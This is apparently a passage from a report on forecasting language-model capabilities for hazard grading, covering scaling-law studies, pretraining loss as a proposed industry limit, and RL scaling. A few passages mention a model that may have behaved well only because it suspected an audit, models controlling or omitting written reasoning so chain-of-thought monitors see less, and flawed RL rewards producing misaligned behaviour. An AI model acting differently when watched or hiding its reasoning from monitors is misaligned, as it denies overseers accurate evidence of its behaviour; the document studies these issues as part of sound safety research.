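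*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares the two-step method with forecasting scores directly from compute. On larger models held out of the fitting, the two-step forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve, against 1.5 points for the paper's own direct formula. On a set of science questions, one two-step curve fitted the small models more closely than a direct alternative but extrapolated worse, so a close fit to past models is weak evidence that a forecast will hold.

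A further problem is that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though loss is not. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Using five model families and twelve tests, they traced how each question's score is calculated from the model's probabilities.

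The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives the correct answer out of everything it could write next. On the science test that is the paper's main example, the logarithm of this probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The calculation then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, after which only about 40% of questions still had a correlation that high. The last step, which gives a mark if the correct option has the highest probability, weakened the relationship further.

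Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from smaller models because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 is marked right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, and these probabilities can vary by orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct answer. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these shifts, and switching to the Brier score doesn't help because it also depends on the wrong options.

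Scores on a multiple-choice exam about dangerous biology would also be hard to forecast for this reason, although an attacker never sees a list of options. Graders who want a measure they can forecast should probably record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as well as the score.

### Why studies disagree about task trends

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks followed an orderly trend, which looks hard to reconcile with the small forecasting errors that Krajewski and colleagues reported. On the other 28 tasks, some scores fell with scale, some rose and then fell, some were very noisy or had no trend, and some jumped. The trends also depended on the experimental setup. On one reading-comprehension task, changing the separate text used to measure loss changed which training text seemed better. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly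 in one group's models and improved cleanly in another's.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained their own models on a single recipe. They kept the mixture of web text, code and mathematics fixed and used 20 tokens of text per parameter. They then fitted

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve tests the average error was 2.0 points. The worst was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also extended the formula to the chance that at least one of several attempts at a coding problem succeeds, with an average error of 2.8 points on held-back results. For a hazard that an attacker can attempt repeatedly,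 that is the more useful number.

Differences in design explain much of the gap. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed models that other groups had trained on several bodies of text, while Krajewski and colleagues changed almost nothing except scale. Some of the 46 tasks came from BIG-Bench, and Krajewski and colleagues accept that mixed tests of that kind can produce steps or reversals. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, since results near chance are noisy. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as regular. Lourie and colleagues wanted scores to follow a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of loss, so they counted an S-shaped rise as irregular, but the formula −log Q = A/C^α can describe such a rise.

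Both results can therefore be right. A developer can create most of the favourable conditions, though at considerable expense, by training a new series of small models on the exact recipe planned for the large one. But the developer can't ensure that the small models will score above chance. In the Apple work, models trained only on web text stayed near chance in code and mathematics, which left no trend to fit. The same problem arises when a dangerous ability is absent from every small model.

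### Seeing an ability before it appears

One way round this is to make the task easier until small models can do some of it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did so by training models further on examples of the task. They used saved checkpoints of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, which means earlier in training, and more examples moved the starting point earlier still. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve for the starting point,

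loss at the start of the rise = k (log n)^a + c

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and c are constants. Setting n to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

On four tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, the forecast starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases, the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. But an error of 0.1 can matter a lot. In the invented example above, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes nearly seven times as much compute. The method also forecasts where a rise begins but not how high it will go, so a grader would know that an ability is coming but not whether it will be dangerous.

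van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model alone and give it hints. They show it the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence each word it writes. A small model that scores near zero on the original test scores better as the hints increase, and its score rises smoothly. More hints have much the same effect as more compute, so one formula covers both:

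score = max(F, l + (u − l) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of compute, and H is the amount of help. F sets the floor, and l and u set the lower and upper limits of the curve. The three β constants control how quickly compute and help raise the score. After fitting the formula to small models at every level of help, the researchers set H to zero and C to the large model's value.

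The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same recipe. Without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored 2% or less on GSM8K. Using hints from the stronger model, the researchers forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. In another family, with only two small models to fit, the ordinary curve forecast a score of nearly 100% when the true score was 12%, while the forecast using hints was off by 3 points.

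This is the most direct evidence against the third premise. The forecast worked across a thousandfold increase in compute, even though the small models could hardly do the task. But its accuracy depended on repeated training runs. The average error across forecasts from different sets of small models was 3.3 points when most sizes were trained with several random seeds, and 10.2 points with the original runs, which mostly had one seed per size. That fits the earlier evidence that whether a small run acquires an ability depends on chance.

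The tests also somewhat favoured the method. The researchers chose the shape of the formula after examining results from the whole series, including the large models. Their main comparisons also omitted any test on which every model in a family scored zero. That makes sense for measuring errors in a rising score, but it leaves out an important kind of mistake, forecasting an ability that never arrives, and a grader would want to know how often that happens.

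Hints also require worked solutions, which come with school mathematics tests. A worked solution for a novel attack on a power grid would itself be dangerous to write down, and nobody could write one for something no person has done.

### Forecasting from other models, or from the start of a run

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses information that a series of small models doesn't provide: scores for thousands of open models that many developers had adapted after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that 98% of models fall below. The resulting curve describes the scores developers can reach with a given amount of compute and current methods, which are more relevant to a grader than the average score.

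They fitted the curve to one period and checked it on models from the following three months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But the check only covered levels of compute that both periods shared, so it tested whether the curve held over time, not whether it extended to larger models. Taking compute into account also helped less than one might expect. Across the six tests, the share of models below the curve missed the 98% target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

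Mathematics scores kept rising above the curve. Using a separate statistical model of size and time, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score on hard competition problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. The improvement came from changes in how people trained and adapted models of that size. A hazard grade based on size or compute would have missed nearly all of it.

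Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a run's later scores from its early ones, instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 open pretraining runs. It uses the scores from the first fifth of a run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual pieces of text, to forecast scores for the remaining four fifths. Across 66 tasks its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. The network's 80% prediction ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow.

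These forecasts come too late for a grade given on the first day, but they could help a developer revise the grade during the run, while most of the compute is still unused. The network has been applied only to multiple-choice tests, and Hu and colleagues warn that tasks requiring a written answer may behave differently.

The methods differ in what they forecast, so their errors are only loosely comparable:

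| Forecast | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: coding pass rate | At least 1,000 times the compute | Very small on the published group of problems |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2026: loss only | A model about 8 times as large | Small, if well tuned |
| Krajewski and colleagues: test scores | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average |
| Snell and colleagues: loss at which an ability appears | Up to 4 times the compute | Within 0.1 |
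| van Adrichem and colleagues: scores from near zero | 1,000 times the compute on Delphi | 3 points on Delphi, median of 4.3 across families |
| Hu and colleagues: test scores | From the first fifth of a run to its end | 2.0 points on average |
| Zhang and colleagues: best attainable score | Three months, at similar compute | Share below the line within 2 points on four of six tests |

### How forecast error becomes grading error

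Suppose a company gives a training run the higher hazard grade if it expects the finished model to solve at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the forecast is 46%. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 4.3 points, as in the hinted forecasts, their standard deviation is about 6.4 points. The true score will then lie between 38% and 54% four times in five, a range that includes the 50% threshold.

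A developer who looks only at the central forecast will choose the lower grade, and has about a 27% chance of being wrong. To keep the chance below 5%, the developer would have to give the higher grade to any run with a forecast above 39.5%. Other sizes of error give quite different rules:

| Typical error in the forecast | Chance that a forecast of 46% hides a score of 50% or more | Highest forecast for which the lower grade is safe 95% of the time |
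|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points (mean) | 6% | 45.9% |
| 4.3 points (median) | 27% | 39.5% |
| 21 points (median) | 45% | None |

The last row uses the median error that van Adrichem and colleagues found for ordinary curves fitted without hints. At that level of error, even a forecast of zero leaves more than a 5% chance that the run will cross the threshold, so every run gets the higher grade regardless of its forecast.

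The bell curve understates the chance of large errors, because real forecasts are occasionally very wrong, like the one that predicted nearly 100% when the result was 12%. Those misses came from small models that scored near zero, as small models usually do on an ability that has yet to appear. The calculation also assumes that the threshold is correct. If a model that solves 45% of the tasks is already dangerous, an accurate forecast will still produce the wrong grade.

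### The missing evidence on dangerous capabilities

None of these forecasts concerns a dangerous capability. The tests cover school mathematics, general knowledge, reading, common sense, grammar and programming. The programming tests are HumanEval and a harder set of coding problems on which Snell and colleagues tried their method. Programming comes closest to a dangerous capability because it is relevant to hacking, but breaking into a network takes much more than writing a short function.

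Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts, a developer would spend an average of $600,000 to $1 million to see a single success, and far more to measure the success rate well. Smaller models are cheaper to run but succeed less often. The researchers suggest that hints could help, for instance by replaying the first part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it. They have not tried this on safety tests, but they say it would be especially worthwhile there.

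The forecast errors in the tables are more likely to understate than overstate the errors for the capabilities that matter to a grader, such as hacking. An attack is a long sequence of steps, so forecasts of its success are very sensitive to small errors. Hacking could still prove as easy to forecast as mathematics.

### What remains of the third premise

Abrupt capabilities in pretraining can sometimes be forecast from smaller models. The Delphi forecast is one example, and Snell and colleagues provide others over smaller gaps in scale. Models that show almost no ability can still provide enough information to forecast a substantial score at a much larger scale.

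The successful forecasts required a named task, solutions or training examples for it, and a series of related models. The best results also depended on a single training recipe and repeated runs. Nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work for dangerous capabilities, or that they still work when a developer changes the recipe for the large run. A developer can reasonably use them to set a preliminary hazard grade if the grade allows for forecasting error and covers only the capabilities tested.

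## Whether pretraining loss can serve as the grade

The successful capability forecasts all needed a named task, and a grader can't name every dangerous task in advance. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so no one has to decide which abilities matter. A developer can also forecast it from small runs before the large one begins. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to pretraining loss.

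### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it needs to record only what its predictions missed. In his view, most other techniques in AI make use of the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor, and surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. If he is right, loss could be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

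Pachocki refers to loss by its other name, log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance. For a loss of L, the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token is e^(−L).

OpenAI measures pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its internal code, the same kind of test it used for its GPT-4 forecast. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff joking that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

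GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. Pachocki associates that level with fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT (Cornelißen, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%. According to a summary of his account (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), later models went below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%, but does not know what they will be.

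In a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage from Pachocki. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross the first until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. Pachocki wants the industry to settle the numbers, and several OpenAI employees quickly replied to critics that this was not yet a specific proposal.

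Another advantage of pretraining loss is that developers can measure it before the RL stage, when the model has not yet practised with tools. Loss also saturates much less than benchmark scores, which level off as models approach full marks.

### Two laboratories, two scales

Laboratories can't share a single limit on pretraining loss unless they measure loss on the same scale, and they currently don't. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage of code. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the first model's loss per token is 0.8. If the other cuts it into 400, the second model's is 0.5. Only the second model is below a limit of 0.6, even though both compress the passage equally well.

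Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the effect of different tokenizers. Loss also depends on the test text, which is harder to standardize. Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5.2, has a published loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but each company used its own test data, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on. An outside body would probably have to hold that text, since OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic its private code to use as test data.

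### A forecast for one run and a trend over the years

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), plots OpenAI's figures against time and fits two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

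Anyone who had relied on the slower line would have been badly wrong. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. Late 2026 is about 3.7 years later, so the forecast is

0.91 − 3.7 × 0.022 ≈ 0.83

OpenAI reported a model near 0.76. The gap of 0.07 equals a little over three years of progress at the old rate. At that rate, the first model to reach 0.70 would have arrived in 2032. But OpenAI's internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026, and at the new rate the remaining 0.032 would take about two and a half months.

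This failure is weak evidence about whether a developer can forecast the loss of a planned run. That forecast uses the loss law, the model's size, the amount of text and small runs on the same recipe, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was accurate. A yearly trend uses only the date. It combines the effects of bigger budgets, better algorithms and company decisions about what to train, any of which can change abruptly. A grader assessing a particular run needs the developer's kind of forecast, so the failure matters mainly to a government that needs the yearly trend to decide how many years it has to prepare safeguards.

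gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, argues that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied the accumulated improvements and, with plenty of unused computing power available, scaled up several times in quick succession. gw presents this as the null hypothesis, not as established fact. If it is correct, part of the drop was a one-off and the slope should ease once OpenAI has caught up.

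An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this more plausible. Epoch argued that spending on training after pretraining could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, so GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Someone who had followed OpenAI's budgets could have expected pretraining to pick up again, but could hardly have predicted the size of the fall.

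Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The post also raises a concern about the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss on each. Without a correction, the graph would omit some real progress before 2026, and the old slope would look too flat. However, the tokenizer changed long before February 2026, so the change could exaggerate the break but not create it.

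Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check on gw's account. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that loss on Anthropic's own test fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 seven months later, a rate of about 0.043 a year. The comparison slightly overstates the recent rate because it ends with an unreleased model. METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic, though a less clear one than at OpenAI. A backlog peculiar to OpenAI would not explain a speed-up at Anthropic, so gw's account is probably right about part of the break but incomplete as a general explanation.

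### From a loss to a dangerous ability

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, the grader must still work out what a model at that loss can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, responded to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Pachocki's own list supports him, because it pairs losses with abilities that people had already observed and includes none for the next window.

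Pretraining loss is poorly suited to be a hazard grade, because a grade should indicate which controls to apply. A model that can hack calls for strict isolation, while one that can help design a pathogen calls for different controls, and a loss of 0.70 does not distinguish between them. Loss is better suited to be a warning. A developer can reasonably take extra care when loss falls below any level it has handled before, even without knowing which capabilities the model will have.

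Averaging also hides large improvements on rare subjects. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text concerns some hazardous subject, and a better model raises its typical probability on those tokens from 5% to 37%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.0002. A developer would never notice that change, especially if the test text were ordinary company code.

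Patel points out that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a task. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, but those models all learned from the same mixture of text and had no RL stage. When developers change the mixture or add RL, loss predicts scores less reliably, and the record of OpenAI's models shows how much less.

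The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculated these scores with its own version of the index, which gives slightly different numbers. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147.06 on Epoch AI's.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | ECI, Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
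| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while pretraining loss fell by only 0.002. The two models differed mostly in the RL stage. A 22-point gain is large, since OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's public scale rose by only 8 points in the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose 27 points while loss fell by 0.141, about seventy times as much as from GPT-4o to o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

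The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Loss and capability scores also did not speed up at the same time. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster when reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread with posts from as late as 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) separated the companies and found that the change in mid-to-late 2024 was OpenAI's. Its ECI scores began rising about twice as fast while its loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall sharply, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index changed trend to match.

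Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll describes their note, models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Increasing that gain can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Both indices reflect such increases because they let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time. METR labels the note a hypothesis that has had less review than its reports.

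This explanation fits the jump from GPT-4o to o3 well, since reasoning models are the ones that learned to use long answers. What happened in 2026 is less clear. OpenAI's gains from longer answers may have slowed just as its pretraining improved, leaving the overall pace of progress about the same. Or the benchmarks may have missed what the better pretraining added. The difference matters for grading, because in the second case the newer models are more capable than their scores suggest.

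### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's pretraining losses and argued against relying on them. He agrees with Pachocki that laboratories need shared measures for pacing development, and he calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

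Kaplan's first concern is the gains from RL, and he cites the scores for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5 as evidence. His next is gaming, because a limit that depends on loss gives developers a reason to make their loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several ways he thinks they could do this. They can change how the size of the training updates shrinks towards the end of pretraining, add other objectives alongside next-token prediction, or switch to a method such as text diffusion that doesn't minimise the usual loss. They can also leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. None of these methods necessarily makes the finished model weaker after RL.

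None of these ways of raising the loss would hurt the developer's business much, because customers never see the loss. Making a finished model's ECI score look worse is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching the lie. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, also thought it would be easy to raise loss while barely affecting the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, though he conceded that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. An agreement could require everyone to finish pretraining in a standard way before measuring, which would remove some of the methods on Kaplan's list, but it would do little about a developer who had chosen a different objective from the start.

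The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on loss could make models more dangerous. A laboratory that reached the limit would still want to improve its models, so it would put a smaller pretrained model through much heavier RL, or slip next-token prediction into the RL stage. He thinks flawed rewards in that stage are a major source of misaligned behaviour. He supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that entered post-training together, in which the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better.

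This evidence is thin, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it might be under test, so it may have behaved well because it suspected an audit. The comparison also varies the pretrained model, while the worry is about what happens when a laboratory uses far more RL to compensate for a weak pretrained model. Testing that would require training several copies of one small model with different amounts of RL.

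One OpenAI finding supports Pachocki's side. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this, and adds that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He answers that monitoring models will also improve with pretraining. Perhaps they will, but a better monitor doesn't help much when a model doesn't write its reasoning down. On the evidence so far, loss may be a better guide to how hard a model is to monitor than to how much damage it could do. Loss would then suit Pachocki's milestone, which concerns monitoring, better than his list of capabilities does.

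Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add later measures, including a general capability score such as ECI for the finished model and internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work still has a human in the loop. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a lab would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. The later measures all require a model that has finished pretraining, and most require one that has finished RL, so they can't supply a grade on the first day of a run.

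### Where loss helps a grader

Loss compares well with compute, the other number available on the first day. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that figure to define the models they cover. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have made loss a much better indicator of capability than total compute. A law that set a loss threshold would therefore have kept up with progress that a compute threshold missed. But in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) faulted laws built around pretraining scale because developers were already turning to other methods, and a law based on loss would have the same fault.

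Loss can roughly rank runs that one developer trains in similar ways. In Anthropic's figures for seven models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased, the model with the lower loss had the higher ECI score in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is Opus 5.5, which scored higher than an internal model from August (177.4 against 175.8) despite its higher loss (0.243 against 0.238). But Anthropic's RL was presumably improving over the same months, so the date would have ranked the models nearly as well. ECI also measures general capability, and nobody has published a similar comparison for hacking or virology. The ranking fails between companies, or between recipes with very different amounts of RL, as it does for GPT-4.5 and o3.

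Loss is more useful as a one-way trigger for review. If a planned run's forecast loss is lower than that of every model the developer has already tested, the run gets a stricter grade until somebody has examined a checkpoint. A higher forecast leaves the grade unchanged. Forecasts are precise enough for this, since a 1% error at a loss of 0.70 is 0.007, about a third of the width of Pachocki's window. Developers would still have an incentive to game the measure, because they could avoid the stricter grade by reporting a higher loss, but they could not use a high loss to get a lower grade than they would have had without the trigger.

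Grading a run more strictly because its pretraining loss is very low makes most sense when the grade determines how the weights are protected. Pretraining supplies the knowledge that later training draws on, so someone who steals the model can add the RL stage themselves, whatever the developer had planned for that stage.

Applied to OpenAI's past models, the rule would have flagged GPT-4.5, where the extra care would have had little benefit, and GPT-6.2 Astra, where it was plainly warranted. It would have missed o1 and o3. Catching those would have required a separate trigger based on the amount and kind of RL OpenAI planned to do.

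## What reinforcement learning adds, and harm during training itself

A trigger based on planned RL is useful only if the developer can estimate what capabilities that RL will add. The developer can't get this estimate from pretraining loss, as the jump from GPT-4o to o3 showed.

RL is one of several things that raise capability after pretraining. Tools let a model run its own program, read the error message and try again. Longer reasoning gives it more chances to catch a mistake before it answers. Elicitation continues as long as anyone has access to the model, because testers, customers and thieves all look for prompts and extra training that get more out of it. A forecast of the pretrained model's capabilities therefore covers only part of what the hazard grade must account for.

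### Forecasting the gains from RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues ran the first large systematic study of how performance grows with RL compute. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is an hour of work by one AI chip. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

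C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL begins. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the rise.

To test the curve, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it over the rest, and the later results followed it closely. With Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours, and it held up to 45,000. Three separate runs of the same recipe suggested that the estimated ceiling could be off by about 2 percentage points either way.

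These forecasts are good, but they predict the later part of an RL run from its earlier part, which a grader doesn't have on the first day. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law connecting RL gains to pretraining compute, model size and RL data. Without such a law, the developer has to start the RL stage, or a small version of it, to get a curve to extend.

The start of the curve also reveals little about the ceiling. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is roughly R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. In this invented example, both models start at 20% and B is 2:

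| GPU-hours of RL | Ceiling 60%, midpoint at 10,000 hours | Ceiling 80%, midpoint at 12,250 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 5,000 | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| 40,000 | 57.6% | 74.9% |

At 5,000 hours, ordinary noise would hide the difference between the two models, but by 40,000 hours they are 17 points apart. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the levelling-off usually appears late, beyond the reach of most RL runs with limited compute. It finds that the S-shaped curve and a straight line drawn against the logarithm of compute both fit the existing results almost perfectly. Both also extrapolated reliably to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less consistently in coding and planning, which are closer to hacking than mathematics is.

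Khatri and colleagues note that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A developer planning an increase of that size would be extrapolating well beyond the tested factor of two.

The ceiling depends on the recipe too. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting a model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Some methods that were ahead at small scale fell behind at large scale. Developers often settle the RL recipe late, so a forecast they make on the first day may be for a recipe they never use.

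Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems. When each training update used only a small batch of problems, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while this pass rate kept rising. A smooth RL curve can therefore mislead us about what a model can do on other tasks. They also left agentic training, in which a model acts over many steps, to future work. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the hinting method on families of both pretrained and finished models, but to predict a large model's results from smaller models in the same family. They likewise mention long agentic tasks and RL scaling only as possible later uses.

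### What the pretrained model already contains

Forecasting would be easier if RL only made existing abilities more reliable, but researchers disagree about whether that is all it does. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) cites work finding that RL with automatically checked answers mainly sharpens solutions the pretrained model could already produce. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a study in which prolonged RL uncovered strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

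If the first view is right, testers could find an ability before RL makes it dependable by giving the pretrained model enough attempts. This works poorly for tasks that require tools, because many pretrained models can't reliably write a correctly formatted command. They score near zero on these tasks however many attempts they get, even if they could otherwise do the work, such as fixing a program.

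Yu and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, found a way around this for software repair. They replayed successful attempts by finished models from several companies, running the task's tests after every change to the code. They defined the decisive step as the first change that made the tests pass. They then gave a pretrained model everything before that step and measured what probability it gave to the successful action, and whether it could pick that action from a list that also contained failed ones. They also let the model write its own continuations and checked whether any of them passed.

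They tried this on ten open models and compared the results with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The probability measure ranked the models in almost the same order as those scores, with a rank correlation of 0.964, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a list of ten, that is equivalent to swapping three pairs of neighbours. Ordinary programming tests did much worse. HumanEval, on which OpenAI had accurately forecast GPT-4's performance, had a correlation of −0.394.

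This is enough to choose between pretrained models, which is what Yu and colleagues designed it for, but a hazard grader also needs to know how high each model will score. When the researchers gave three of the pretrained models identical additional training, the order again matched. The models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, while the developers' own finished versions had scored 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. Differences in the later training and in how the tests were run moved each model's score by 7 to 10 points.

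The method also depends on successful attempts by stronger models. This works for a company that is catching up, but a company whose next model may be the first to break into a certain kind of system has no successful attempt to replay. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extends the approach of Snell and colleagues to SWE-bench by training small models on examples of the task, and suggests that their progress may predict the scores of larger models. Someone would still have to supply the examples for a novel attack.

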